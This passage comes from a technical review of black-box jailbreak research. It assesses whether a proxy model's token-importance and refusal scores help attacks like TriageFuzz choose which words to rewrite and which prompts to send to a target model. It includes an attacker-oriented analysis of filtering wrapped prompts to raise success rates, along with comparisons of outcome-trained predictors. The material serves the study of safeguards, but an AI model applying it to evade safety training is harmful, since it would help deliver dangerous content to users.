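These results are for attention summed over all heads, while TriageFuzz uses a single head. The distribution of attention across heads was specific to each model. When Maiorca and colleagues grouped heads by depth, the correlation between models with different architectures was only 0.37, compared with 0.99 between two halves of the documents on the same model. A head that responds to harmful words in Llama 3.1 may therefore have no counterpart in the target model.

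### Lower agreement on short prompts

The Maiorca documents are up to 2,048 tokens long. Jailbreak requests are often much shorter, and agreement on short texts can be considerably lower. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) added random noise to the attention weights of DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, to make ten variants of one model. It ranked the tokens in ten short sentences by the attention they received. The average rank correlation between variants was 0.64. The order of neighbouring tokens often changed, and "extremely" and "poor" swapped places about half the time.

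Words like these together express one idea, so a small change in the model can shift importance from one to the other. The same may happen with a harmful verb and its object, as in the Llama 2 example. This shift matters little in an attack that rewrites phrases, because both words are likely to fall in the same phrase.

The lowest agreement between models comes from a study of complete replies. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, replaced each word in a prompt with similar words, sampled several replies to each version, and measured how much the distribution of replies changed. Rank correlations between the seven models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with an average of 0.15. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14, even though both come from the same developer.

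This measure is more relevant to an attacker than attention because it reflects what the models write. But sampling noise probably lowered the correlations a lot. In the medical prompt that Rauba and colleagues used to compare the models' scores, none of the five highest-ranked words had a statistically significant effect. If most of the differences between words are noise, even two runs of the same model will rank them differently. The experiment was also small, so it is weak evidence that the models truly disagree. But it does show that an attacker can learn little about a target's replies from a high correlation on attention.

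### Are borrowed scores useful?

Scores from one model can be useful for another even if the two rank tokens differently. In *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) used cheap models to explain the answers of expensive ones, including GPT-4o. They used LIME and a version of SHAP, which both fit a simple model to the outputs for altered inputs, in this case 1,000.

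The main test was fidelity, or how accurately this simple model predicted the target's answers to altered inputs. Explanations from the cheap models had over 90% of the fidelity of those made on the target itself and cost 88.2% less.

The researchers used two safeguards when producing these results. Before using a proxy for a task, they checked on up to 50 inputs that its explanations reached at least 90% of the fidelity of the target's explanations. They then used the proxy's explanation for an input only if both models gave the same answer, and otherwise generated one from the target.

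An attacker could copy the second safeguard with few queries by checking that the proxy and the target both refuse a prompt. The first would take too many, because generating the target's own explanations for 50 inputs, at 1,000 queries each, requires 50,000. An attacker limited to 25 queries would have to trust the proxy's explanations without comparing them to the target's.

*Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* also tested the scores on practical tasks. In one, the researchers removed as many worked examples as possible from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tests, random removal eliminated 45.9% of the examples, the proxy's scores 55.4%, and GPT-4o's own scores 60.5%. The paper describes the proxy as reaching 91.7% of the result with GPT-4o's scores. Random removal reaches 76% by the same measure, so it is fairer to say that the proxy's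 scores provided about two thirds of the improvement over random removal that GPT-4o's scores did.

The other job was to remove examples that someone had altered to mislead the model. The proxy's scores provided 93% to 97% of the benefit of using the model's own scores. On a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy was 79.6% after random removal, 90.7% with the proxy's scores and 91.5% with its own. Finding a harmful example is probably easier than ranking useful ones, since any competent model can notice that an example has the wrong answer.

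### Small models that choose what large models read

Prompt compression provides another test of borrowed scores. In *Speculative Prefill* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model reads a long prompt and selects the parts that a larger model will see:

1. The small model reads the prompt and can also write the first few tokens of a reply.
2. For each prompt token, the method takes the highest attention from any head in any layer, then averages this over the last prompt token and any reply tokens.
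3. It smooths the scores, divides the prompt into chunks and keeps the chunks with the highest averages.
4. The large model receives only those chunks, along with their original positions.

With only 10% of the tokens, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model still scored above 99% on finding facts in long texts, and its question-answering accuracy either rose or fell by less than two percentage points. Its scores fell much more on tasks that depend on the whole text. For example, its average score on counting tasks, such as finding the most common words in a prompt, fell from 97–100% to 70–80%.

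Those models came from the same family. In *Cross-Family Speculative Prefill*, Upasani, Raju and colleagues (2026) tried the method with small and large models from different families. To avoid the tokenizer problem, they turned the chosen chunks back into text, which the large model then tokenized itself. When the target, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, received 25% of the prompt, its accuracy was 29.4% with chunks chosen by a small Llama model and 29.6% with chunks chosen by a small Qwen model. Its accuracy with the full prompt was 31.2%.

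The test can barely distinguish good choices from bad ones, so this result is weak evidence of excellent transfer between families. The benchmark, LongBench v2, offers four answers to each question, so guessing would score about 25%. Results for stronger models are more informative. DeepSeek-R1 scored 58.3% on the same benchmark with the full prompt. With 6% of the prompt, it scored 54.1% when a Llama model with 8 billion parameters chose the text and 47.9% when a Qwen model with 1.7 billion did. Upasani and colleagues attribute the success of larger draft models mainly to their ability to handle longer prompts. When the task was finding bugs in code, keeping 15% of the prompt reduced DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 74.4% to 62.4%.

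Galim, Ewer and colleagues (2025), in *Draft-Based Approximate Inference for LLMs*, compared the scores as well as the results. Importance scores from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters were strongly correlated, and larger draft models agreed more closely with the target. They also proved that, under certain conditions, two attention layers that receive the same input and produce similar outputs must have similar attention weights. The proof covers one layer at a time, whereas the layers of two separately trained models don't receive the same input.

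Their comparison of compression methods shows how much performance depends on knowing the question. On a set of long-document tasks, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model averaged 47.8 with full prompts, 43.7 when a small Qwen model selected the text after reading the question, and 30.9 with LLMLingua-2, which scores tokens without considering the question. The methods differ in other ways too, but most of the useful information seems to be in how the text relates to the question.

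Maiorca and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they used a 0.5-billion-parameter model's attention to help larger models decide which parts of a text to keep in memory. This improved 13 of 15 results, by up to 6.3 points. However, they had to fit a separate conversion for each larger model using its internal data, which a black-box attacker couldn't do.

### Why refusal may be a harder case

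Models that correctly answer a question from a document have to use the text that contains the answer, such as the one sentence that gives a train's departure time. A small model can find that text even if it works differently from the large one. Refusals don't have to depend on the same text in this way, and two models may refuse the same request because of different words.

Lin and colleagues' example is consistent with this. The words had nearly equal importance on the base version of Llama 2, so the disagreement about the top word arose only between models with safety training. One request can't establish a pattern, but it suggests that safety training creates the differences in word importance that an attacker wants to find on a proxy model and use against the target.

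Compression also tolerates more error than an attack does. A small model that keeps a quarter of a long document can include many useless passages as long as it also includes the right one, but someone attacking a 15-word request has to find the two or three words that matter. *Speculative Prefill* works less well on short prompts with little unnecessary information, and most harmful requests in the standard benchmarks are like this.

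Models should agree more easily about refusals because many harmful requests contain a word that almost any safety-trained model would react to. A proxy could find that word without matching the target's policy in detail. The two Llama 2 models agreed on the top two words. Agreement is probably high for blunt requests like this one and lower for requests whose harm depends on context, or for prompts that an attack has already rewritten several times.

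Researchers could settle much of this with a fairly simple experiment. They would delete each token in turn from several hundred refused requests, record the change in the probability of refusal on a range of open-weight chat models, and report how much the top-k tokens overlap for each pair of models. Chen and colleagues could have run this test on the six open-weight models they attacked.

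## Does a proxy's judgement of intent predict what the target will do?

After using token scores to decide which words to change, an attacker must choose among the rewritten prompts. TriageFuzz uses the proxy's refusal score for this and gives most of the next round's rewrites to the lowest-scoring prompts. This helps only if prompts with low scores succeed more often on the target, which isn't guaranteed because the probe behind the score learned only to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

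### Intent, refusal and success

A prompt's intent does not determine how the target responds, even without an attack. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) collected a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model's replies to 11,000 prompts. The model failed to refuse 37.3% of the harmful ones. Its probability of opening with "I can't" predicted its refusals with an AUROC of 0.764, meaning that a randomly chosen refused prompt had a higher probability than a randomly chosen answered one about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If a model's own probability of opening with a refusal predicts its refusals this imperfectly, a different model's score is unlikely to be very accurate.

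One possible reason is that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately. *HARC* (2026) found that the activation directions corresponding to each diverge in certain layers of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. A model can then represent a prompt as harmful without refusing it. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward models for harmful answers. The models then complied with nearly every harmful request, yet still rated the same requests as policy violations when asked. This training changed the models' weights, which prompt attacks do not, so the result shows only that a model can recognise a request as harmful and still comply.

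The choice of judge can affect an attack's measured success rate even more than the choice of model. Nguyen and colleagues measured an average success rate of 96.0% for attacks in less common languages when they judged success by matching refusal phrases, but 2.7% with a stricter judge. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two other attacks. No score computed from the prompt alone could predict both sets of outcomes.

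### Luo and colleagues' audit

Luo and colleagues tested directly whether a score that recognises harmful intent also predicts attack success. They took 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench and prepared each one both plain and wrapped in a jailbreak format, such as role-play or a claimed research purpose. They spread five formats evenly over both kinds of request, so the format did not indicate whether a request was harmful. The main target was the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that TriageFuzz uses as its default proxy. They used Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, to judge the replies.

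Their score works as follows:

1. They insert three learned vectors, which don't correspond to real words, into the system part of the prompt, before the user's text.
2. They record how much attention the last token pays to these vectors through 20 selected heads.
3. A classifier built from decision trees turns the attention values into a score between 0 and 1. It learned from 2,000 prompts with labels for harmfulness, none of them from JailbreakBench.

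The inserted vectors keep the place of measurement fixed. If a detector measured attention on the prompt's own words, adding a wrapper would change where it measured. The vectors are present only during scoring, and the target answers the prompt without them.

| Llama 3.1 | Plain | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful reply | 5% | 27% |
| AUROC for intent (harmful above harmless) | 0.936 | 0.803 |
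| Outcome AUROC (successful above failed) | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping made the harmful requests more dangerous but also made them look safer. Luo and colleagues' results imply that wrapping lowered the average score by 0.22 for harmful prompts and raised it by 0.03 for harmless ones.

The bottom row compares only harmful prompts with one another. Outcome AUROC is the probability that a random successful attack scores above a random failed one. For example, if two successful attacks scored 0.2 and 0.5 and three failed ones scored 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the successful attack would score higher in one of the six pairs, for an outcome AUROC of 0.17. On the wrapped prompts, which produced 27 successes and 73 failures, the successful attack scored higher in only 22% of pairs.

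This reversal held under other measurements. When Luo and colleagues sampled five new replies to each prompt, the outcome AUROC stayed between 0.202 and 0.252. Four other internal scores, including one that inserted nothing and one based on the logits of refusal words, gave values from 0.145 to 0.248. Llama Guard, used as a prompt classifier, detected harmful intent well, with an AUROC of 0.840 on wrapped prompts, but its outcome AUROC was 0.507, almost exactly chance.

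A value below 0.5 can occur if a model tends to refuse whatever it registers as harmful, because the attacks that get through will then mostly be the ones it registers as less harmful. Luo and colleagues offer a more complicated hypothesis, that the wrapper weakens the features the score measures and separately changes the processes that govern compliance. The plain prompts show the same reversal, so the wrappers can't be its only cause.

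### A poor filter can be a useful guide

The result is bad for a company that wants to block attacks. Luo and colleagues set a threshold meant to block 5% of harmless prompts. It blocked 42.5% of the attacks that would have failed anyway, but only 14.8% of the successful ones (4 of 27). That is still about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would stop if it blocked the same share of harmless prompts.

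Luo and colleagues write about filters, but their figures also matter to attackers. The rest of this part is analysis, not a finding of theirs. An attacker who prefers low-scoring prompts wants an outcome AUROC below 0.5. A value of 0.220 means that a randomly chosen successful prompt scores lower than a randomly chosen failed one 78% of the time. By this reading, the score does roughly what the refusal score is supposed to do for TriageFuzz.

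An attacker could raise the success rate by sending only the prompts that pass the filter. Of the 100 wrapped harmful prompts, 65 passed and 23 of those succeeded, which would raise the rate from 27% to 35%. At a stricter threshold, meant to block 10% of harmless prompts, 33 passed and 19 of those succeeded, a rate of 58%. The attacker would then need an average of 1.7 queries per success instead of 3.7, but would get fewer successes in total. However, these results use Llama's score to predict Llama's own replies, while an attacker with a proxy needs the proxy's score to predict another model's replies.

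### Three scoring models and three targets

Luo and colleagues computed the score separately on Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models and compared each version with the replies of all three. Each cell in this table gives the outcome AUROC, with its 95% confidence interval, for the same 100 wrapped harmful prompts.

| Model that supplies the score | Target: Llama (27 successes) | Target: Mistral (70 successes) | Target: Qwen (10 successes) |
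|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.220 (0.109–0.343) | 0.491 (0.363–0.623) | 0.163 (0.024–0.358) |
| Mistral | 0.292 (0.183–0.411) | 0.470 (0.345–0.598) | 0.190 (0.061–0.343) |
| Qwen | 0.172 (0.085–0.275) | 0.386 (0.272–0.505) | 0.078 (0.027–0.139) |

An attacker could use Llama's score to predict which of two prompts will succeed against Qwen, because the lower-scoring prompt is the successful one in 84% of pairs. The score doesn't help against Mistral, where the figure is 51%, close to chance.

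The choice of target matters more than the choice of proxy. All three scores, including Mistral's own, predict Qwen's and Llama's behavior well and Mistral's poorly. Mistral gave harmful replies to 68% of the plain requests and 70% of the wrapped ones, so it had few refusals to predict. When Luo and colleagues added the wrappers, 14 requests went from failure to success and 12 went from success to failure, which looks much more like noise than an effect of the attack.

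Mistral's score still predicts refusals by the stricter models, so a proxy doesn't have to refuse much itself, as long as its activations distinguish more harmful prompts from less harmful ones. The target's own score isn't necessarily the best predictor. Qwen's score predicted Llama's refusals slightly better than Llama's own score did, although the intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance.

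An attacker with a proxy could also ignore the score and check whether the proxy answers the prompt. The rates of disagreement between models that Luo and colleagues report imply that nine of the ten prompts that succeeded on Qwen had also succeeded on Llama. Using Llama's behaviour to predict Qwen's would rank a successful prompt above an unsuccessful one with a probability of 0.85 (counting ties as half), about as good as the 0.84 from Llama's score. For Mistral, the same method gives 0.62, better than the score's 0.51. The method works less well when the proxy is the stricter model. Only 9 of Llama's 27 successes also worked on Qwen, so an attacker who used Qwen as the proxy would discard 18 prompts that work on Llama.

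### Small samples and disagreeing judges

Qwen's figures are fragile because they rest on only ten successes. Each success contributes a tenth of the outcome AUROC, so a single prompt could move it by up to 0.10. The interval for Llama's score on Qwen runs from 0.024 to 0.358. If the scores of successful and failed prompts followed bell curves of equal width, an outcome AUROC of 0.163, near the middle of that interval, would give the lowest-scoring tenth of the prompts a success rate of about 44%, compared with 10% overall. At 0.358, the rate would be only about 20%.

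The cells are also far from independent, because they all reuse the same requests. Luo and colleagues combined the nine cells with 14 from a separate test of stronger attacks and estimated that the 23 together contain about as much information as 2.5 independent cells. The interval lies entirely below 0.5 in 12 of the 23 and entirely above it in none, so the consistent direction is more convincing than any single number.

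It is also uncertain how many of the attacks succeeded. A second judge, a Qwen3 model with a stricter rubric, accepted only 14 of the 27 attacks on Llama that Llama Guard had counted as successes. The two judges agreed on 87% of Llama's replies, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.61 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), but on only 66% of Mistral's. Llama Guard may be the less reliable of the two, since a human check in *MultiBreak* (2026) found that it marks many harmless answers as unsafe. According to *The Great Pretender* (2026), the main result of *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is that automated judges do only slightly better than a coin flip, on average, when they assess replies to attacks.

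Random mistakes by a judge would push an outcome AUROC towards 0.5, so they can't explain a value of 0.220, though they may partly explain Mistral's values near 0.5. Systematic mistakes are more worrying. If Llama Guard tends to flag harmless replies to mild requests, and mild requests also get low scores, the score would seem to predict success when it was really predicting the judge's errors. The second judge makes this less likely, because its stricter labels also gave an outcome AUROC of 0.220 on Llama, but no human checked the replies.

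A judge that required a correct and usable answer would probably count even fewer attacks as successful. *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if the reply is relevant, factually correct, in the right order and sufficiently complete. Nobody appears to have tested whether a proxy's score predicts success by that standard.

### Why the models' scores agree less here

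The three models' scores had pairwise correlations of 0.42 to 0.54, far below the values near 0.90 that Chen and colleagues found for their refusal scores. Most of the gap is probably because Chen and colleagues mixed harmful and harmless prompts, while the lower figures appear to cover only the 100 wrapped harmful prompts.

Correlations shrink when the items being compared are more alike, an effect known as restriction of range. Two people guessing the weights of a group of mice and elephants will rank them in nearly the same order. If they see only the elephants, their rankings will agree much less, even though they are just as good at guessing.

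The size of the gap fits this explanation. As shown earlier, an equal mixture of perfectly separated harmful and harmless prompts has a correlation of 0.75 + 0.25r, where r is the correlation within each group. Setting r to 0.42 and 0.54 gives 0.86 and 0.89. The two papers may have found about the same level of agreement and reported it on different sets of prompts. The comparison is rough because the papers used different scores and Luo and colleagues don't name the type of correlation.

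A proxy can still be useful at the lower correlations, which are the ones relevant to an attacker. Qwen's score correlated with Llama's at roughly 0.5, but it predicted Llama's outcomes about as well as Llama's own score did. This is possible because two scores can differ considerably and still share the part that is related to refusal.

### Choosing between versions of one request

These comparisons are all between different requests, whereas an attacker usually has one request and many versions of it. A score might mainly reflect how blatant each request is, in which case it would predict which requests succeed but help little in choosing between two versions of the same one.

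Luo and colleagues put each request in only one jailbreak format, so they could not directly compare different wrapped versions of the same request. Their closest test used the 95 requests that had failed in plain form, 23 of which succeeded once wrapped. The wrapped score predicted these successes fairly well, with an outcome AUROC of 0.254. The change in score from plain to wrapped predicted them much less well, at 0.421. This suggests a weakness in TriageFuzz, which relies on changes in the score as it rewrites a request.

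Other results are more favourable. A lower wrapped score was still associated with success in a regression that controlled for the plain score, the plain outcome and the format. But some of the signal comes from the format, since the outcome AUROC moved closer to chance, from 0.220 to 0.333, when Luo and colleagues measured each score relative to the average for its format.

They also applied Llama's score to seven published attacks on Llama, most of which search for a prompt automatically. PAIR is the most relevant of these to TriageFuzz, because Chen and colleagues adapted their rewriting instructions from it.

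| Attack | Success: Llama Guard | Success: Qwen3 | Outcome AUROC: Llama Guard | Outcome AUROC: Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 17% | 9% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| AutoDAN | 34% | 20% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 38% | 14% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| TAP | 16% | 6% | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Best-of-N | 94% | 26% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Many-shot | 18% | 18% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| PAIR | 52% | 7% | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The score was close to useless for PAIR. Both intervals include 0.5, and one judge counted 52% of attempts as successes while the other counted 7%, so there may be no reliable outcome to predict. The score did much better on TAP, which also uses a model to rewrite prompts, but that result comes from only 50 requests. These tests again compare one final prompt per request, so they don't establish how well a score chooses between versions of the same prompt.

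Luo and colleagues' fixed wrappers also leave the original request intact, but a rewriting model may change it. A rewrite that turns the request into a harmless question would get a low refusal score, so an attacker who always favours low scores may choose prompts that no longer make the original request.

### Training on outcomes instead of intent

An attacker with enough results from the target could train a score to predict success directly. Luo and colleagues trained one on the same internal features as before, but labelled each attack by its outcome. The new score had an outcome AUROC of 0.930 on wrapped harmful prompts, with successful attacks now scoring higher than failed ones. A filter that used this score and blocked as many prompts as before would let through only about 4 of the 27 successful attacks, instead of 23. Llama's activations therefore contain a lot of information about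 whether an attack will succeed, which the score trained on intent uses badly.

Some formats worked much more often than others, so part of that performance could come from recognising the format. But a predictor that used only each format's success rate reached about 0.77, while the trained score still reached 0.875 on formats left out of its training. With the Qwen3 judge's labels, the trained score fell to 0.883, and there were too few successes to tell whether it had learned more than the formats. On 350 more varied prompts from the WildJailbreak dataset, the method reached 0.725, while a simple model that used only the words in the prompt reached 0.651.

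Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested outcome-trained probes on a much wider range of attacks. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and trained probes on the last token of each prompt to predict whether the attack would succeed. With equal numbers of successes and failures, the probes were over 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. But on attack methods missing from the training data, accuracy was often below the 50% expected from guessing, except for a Mistral model with little safety training.

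These results conflict less than they seem to. The five formats in Luo and colleagues' test all add short pieces of text around an unchanged request, so a predictor trained on four of them has a good chance of working on the fifth. Kirch and colleagues' methods vary more, from disguised spellings to prompts filled with examples. A predictor trained on old attacks is risky for someone inventing a new one because it can be worse than no predictor.

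Both studies predicted a model's replies from its own activations, which a black-box attacker cannot see. In *Distillability of LLM Security Logic*, Zhang, Xi and colleagues (2025) instead trained a separate proxy on the target's observed behaviour. They wrote 75 versions of each of 80 harmful requests and sent every version to each target 20 times. They then fine-tuned a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on 60 of the requests to predict which of two versions of the same request would succeed more often, which is the comparison an attacker needs. They tested it on the other 20 requests.

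| Target | Accuracy: which version gets more harmful replies | Accuracy: which version gets more long replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 79.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.2% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | 73.5% | 79.2% |

Guessing would be right half the time. The study counts a reply of more than 300 characters as long and treats it as a sign that the target did not refuse. For GPT-4o mini, the proxy was much better at predicting refusals than at predicting harmful content. Even if an attacker could predict refusals perfectly, they could not be sure that an attack would succeed.

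The accuracy figures for harmful replies are somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues dropped pairs whose success rates differed by less than 20 percentage points. Close pairs are the hardest to order, and an attacker can't remove them in advance. But 20 attempts per version give only a rough estimate of its success rate, so some of the labels must be wrong and no predictor could have reached 100%. All the versions came from one attack method. The proxy was more accurate on new versions of requests it had already seen, at 83% to 84%, so part of what it learned was specific to those requests.

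The main obstacle is the amount of data. Labelling 75 versions of each of 60 requests 20 times takes 90,000 queries to the target. An attacker limited to 25 queries per request would have to attack 3,600 requests to send that many.

### When a small edit moves the score

TriageFuzz trains its probe on ordinary requests but uses it to score rewritten ones, which is a further weakness. Luo and colleagues found that their intent score's AUROC fell from 0.985 on data similar to its training data to 0.858 on paraphrases. Across a range of altered texts, including paraphrases and translations, a version based on decision trees averaged 0.75, while one based on logistic regression, the method TriageFuzz uses, averaged 0.55. Their classifiers used attention values, whereas TriageFuzz's probe uses hidden states, so its performance may not drop as much.

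A few typing mistakes can change a probe's score. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) trained a probe on the last token of the user's message in a Llama 3.1 model to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the probe detected 97.4% of malicious ones. This fell to 85.4% after an average of 3.3 small changes per prompt, such as a mistyped letter near the end or a missing full stop.

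The scores of most malicious prompts barely changed, but one in twenty fell by at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the temperature of 0.25 used in the earlier example, a fall of that size would multiply a version's weight in TriageFuzz by about seven. The attacker could then devote most of a round to a version that scored lower only because of a typo.

The AUROC for intent fell only slightly, from 0.998 to 0.993, because most malicious prompts still scored above most harmless ones. A high AUROC for intent is of little use to an attacker, who has to rank malicious prompts against each other.

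A typo's effect on the probe depends on where the probe reads. The typo strongly changes the hidden state at its own position, but less than 15% of the change remains ten tokens later. Probes that combined information from the whole message lost at most half a percentage point from the same typos. Adding fixed text after the message and having the probe read the end of that text reduced the loss to 0.6 points. TriageFuzz also reads only the last token. If the chat format adds several tokens after the user's text, they may protect the score in the same way, but Chen and colleagues don't describe this detail.

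David and colleagues also checked whether the typos changed the models' behaviour. They compared three models' replies to clean and altered prompts, using a Claude model as the judge. The comparison included a harsher test with a typo in every second word. The models understood the request the same way in 94.6% of the 594 pairs, but gave an equivalent reply in only 76.6%. Among the 294 malicious pairs, 15 changed from refusal to compliance and 12 from compliance to refusal. Most of the changes to compliance came from the harsher test, so heavy typos sometimes got a harmful request answered even though the model still understood it.

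## How much does the proxy add over random choice or asking the target?

Even if a proxy's scores are informative, they add almost nothing to an attack that would work nearly as well on words picked at random or by the rewriting model itself. A researcher could measure the proxy's contribution by running the same attack three times, changing only whether the words are ranked at random, by the proxy, or by the target. Random ranking provides a baseline, and the target's own scores show roughly the best result a ranking could achieve. The experiment on trimming worked examples from GPT-4o's prompts included all three versions, and the proxy's scores gave about two thirds of the possible improvement over random ranking. Nobody appears to have run all three for a jailbreak.

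### TriageFuzz with random positions

Chen and colleagues come closest to answering this question with an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system to see how much it mattered. They compared TriageFuzz with a version called Uniform, which ignores the token scores and picks the positions to change at random. They ran both on three targets with budgets of 10, 15, 20 and 25 queries, and the version with scores consistently did better. They describe the gap as significant and show it in a chart, but don't state its size in the text.

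Some gap between the proxy and random choice was likely. Suppose a request has 15 words and two of them cause the refusal. Three words picked at random include at least one of the two only 37% of the time, and both of them 3% of the time, so most of Uniform's rewrites would miss both words.

Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because an attacker has better options that need no proxy. In the full version of TriageFuzz, the rewriting model picks the phrases, and it could do much of this from the text alone. Any chat model could tell that "buy" and "bread" matter most in "Where can I buy fresh bread?" Uniform removes both the proxy's scores and the rewriting model's own judgment of which phrases matter, so the gap between Uniform and the full version measures their combined effect.

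Researchers could separate the effect of the proxy's scores from that of the rewriting model by having the rewriting model choose phrases from the plain prompt, without scores. They could also attach the scores to the wrong tokens and see whether the attack gets worse. Chen and colleagues report neither test, though their appendix covers other proxies, other rewriting models and several defences. They also don't test the attack without the refusal score, so that score's contribution is unknown.

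### Swapping the proxy

Chen and colleagues also replaced the default Llama 3.1 proxy with a Qwen2 model and a Mistral model, and changed nothing else. The table gives the attack success rate with each proxy.

| Target | Llama 3.1, 10 queries | Qwen2, 10 queries | Mistral, 10 queries | Llama 3.1, 25 queries | Qwen2, 25 queries | Mistral, 25 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 70.5% | 64.0% | 66.0% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 93.0% |
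| Gemma 2 9B | 59.0% | 57.0% | 58.0% | 93.5% | 89.5% | 90.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 42.5% | 48.0% | 52.5% | 88.0% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 48.5% | 46.5% | 44.5% | 88.0% | 85.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 94.5% | 95.5% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% | 93.0% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| Average | 63.8% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 92.2% | 90.9% | 90.5% |

With 25 queries, the choice of proxy changed the success rate by only 2 to 4 percentage points on each target. Most of these rates are close to the maximum, which leaves little room for a difference. With 10 queries there is more room, and the difference between proxies reached 10 points on Llama 3 8B, but the averages were almost identical.

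Chen and colleagues conclude that TriageFuzz relies on refusal patterns that different models share. The three nearly equal columns in their results fit that explanation, but they fit equally well with the possibility that the scores hardly affect the attack, in which case it wouldn't matter which model supplies them.

The table gives no clear sign that the details of a proxy's scores matter. If they mattered and were partly specific to each model family, a proxy from the target's own family should have an advantage. On Llama 3 8B, however, the Llama proxy did worst at 10 queries and Mistral did best. The Qwen proxy did best on the larger Qwen target, but by only 2.5 points at 10 queries and 1 point at 25. With about 200 requests per test, even the 10-point gap on Llama 3 8B is about as large as chance could plausibly produce, and it is the largest of many comparisons.

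The swap also can't show whether a small model could guide an attack on a much larger one. The three proxies have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Only one of the six targets, Gemma 2 with 9 billion, is larger than all three proxies, and two targets have only 3 billion. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the swap on the commercial services.

### Swapping the rewriting model

Changing the rewriting model made a much bigger difference. With 10 queries, the average success rate over the six targets was 60.0% with Llama 3 8B, 63.8% with the default Vicuna 13B and 82.5% with Gemma 3 12B. On individual targets, the gap between the best and worst rewriting models ranged from 16 to 34.5 points. Chen and colleagues describe TriageFuzz as robust to this choice, but they base that on the results at 25 queries, where the gap was 3 to 6 points.

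The rewriting model both chooses the phrases and rewords them, and the test doesn't separate these two jobs. Gemma 3 may write better prompts, or it may be better at spotting the sensitive phrases, with or without scores, or both. The best rewriting model raised the average by almost 19 points over the default, while the choice of proxy changed it by less than half a point. Much of TriageFuzz's lead over attacks such as PAIR could therefore come from how it uses the rewriting model, for example by restricting the changes to a few phrases.

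### Typing errors in Polish

*Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* does compare a proxy's ranking with random choice, but on classification tasks instead of jailbreaks. The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned three small Polish classifiers, HerBERT, PolBERT and RoBERTa. The five test sets covered unfair clauses in contracts, ratings of online purchases, cyberbullying on Twitter, and the sentiment of reviews from two groups of subjects.
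2. They ranked the words in each text and edited between one and ten of those at the top. Seven kinds of edit changed characters, for instance by imitating slips on a keyboard or dropping the accents from Polish letters. The other three split a word with a space, added a common spelling mistake or substituted a related word.
3. They gave the original and edited texts to three large language models, Bielik, Mistral and Llama 3.1, and counted how many correct answers became wrong.

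They first tried the edits on the small classifiers, where the plain gradient, as described earlier, did no better than chance. SHAP beat random choice however many words they edited. With keyboard slips, editing SHAP's top word changed 5.3% of RoBERTa's correct answers, compared with 2.9% for the plain gradient. With ten words, the rates were 24.9% and 13.5%. Editing three words chosen by SHAP did as much damage as editing nine chosen by the gradient. A good ranking therefore helps a lot when an attacker can change only a few words, at least if the ranking comes from the model under attack.

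For the large models, the researchers used only the RoBERTa rankings from SHAP, because that combination had worked best on the classifiers. The table shows how often keyboard slips turned a correct answer into a wrong one, averaged over the number of words edited. The accuracy figures are for the original texts.

| Test set | RoBERTa: accuracy | Bielik: accuracy | Bielik: answers changed | Mistral: accuracy | Mistral: answers changed | Llama 3.1: accuracy | Llama 3.1: answers changed |
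|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | 85% | 54% | 28.5% | 54% | 7.6% | 45% | 33.3% |
| Purchase ratings | 62% | 50% | 19.6% | 49% | 17.5% | 47% | 34.6% |
| Cyberbullying | 89% | 65% | 45.2% | 82% | 34.8% | 87% | 14.8% |
| Reviews: medicine, hotels | 89% | 40% | 30.2% | 68% | 2.8% | 69% | 5.1% |
| Reviews: products, universities | 72% | 33% | 43.2% | 66% | 7.5% | 67% | 13.7% |

The edits misled the large models in many cases. But the comparison with random words covers only the small classifiers, so these figures don't show that RoBERTa's ranking beat random choice on any of the three targets. Typing errors in random words might have misled the large models nearly as often.

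The low accuracy of the targets makes this more likely. The contract clauses have two possible labels, so guessing would get half of them right, and Llama got only 45%. When a model is close to guessing, almost any change to the text can flip its answer. Dropping accents, one of the mildest edits, changed 22% of Llama's correct answers on this test, so much of the 33% for keyboard slips probably reflects how unstable the answers were. The success rate also ignores wrong answers that the edits corrected, which should be common when a model is guessing, so accuracy may have fallen much less than the table suggests.

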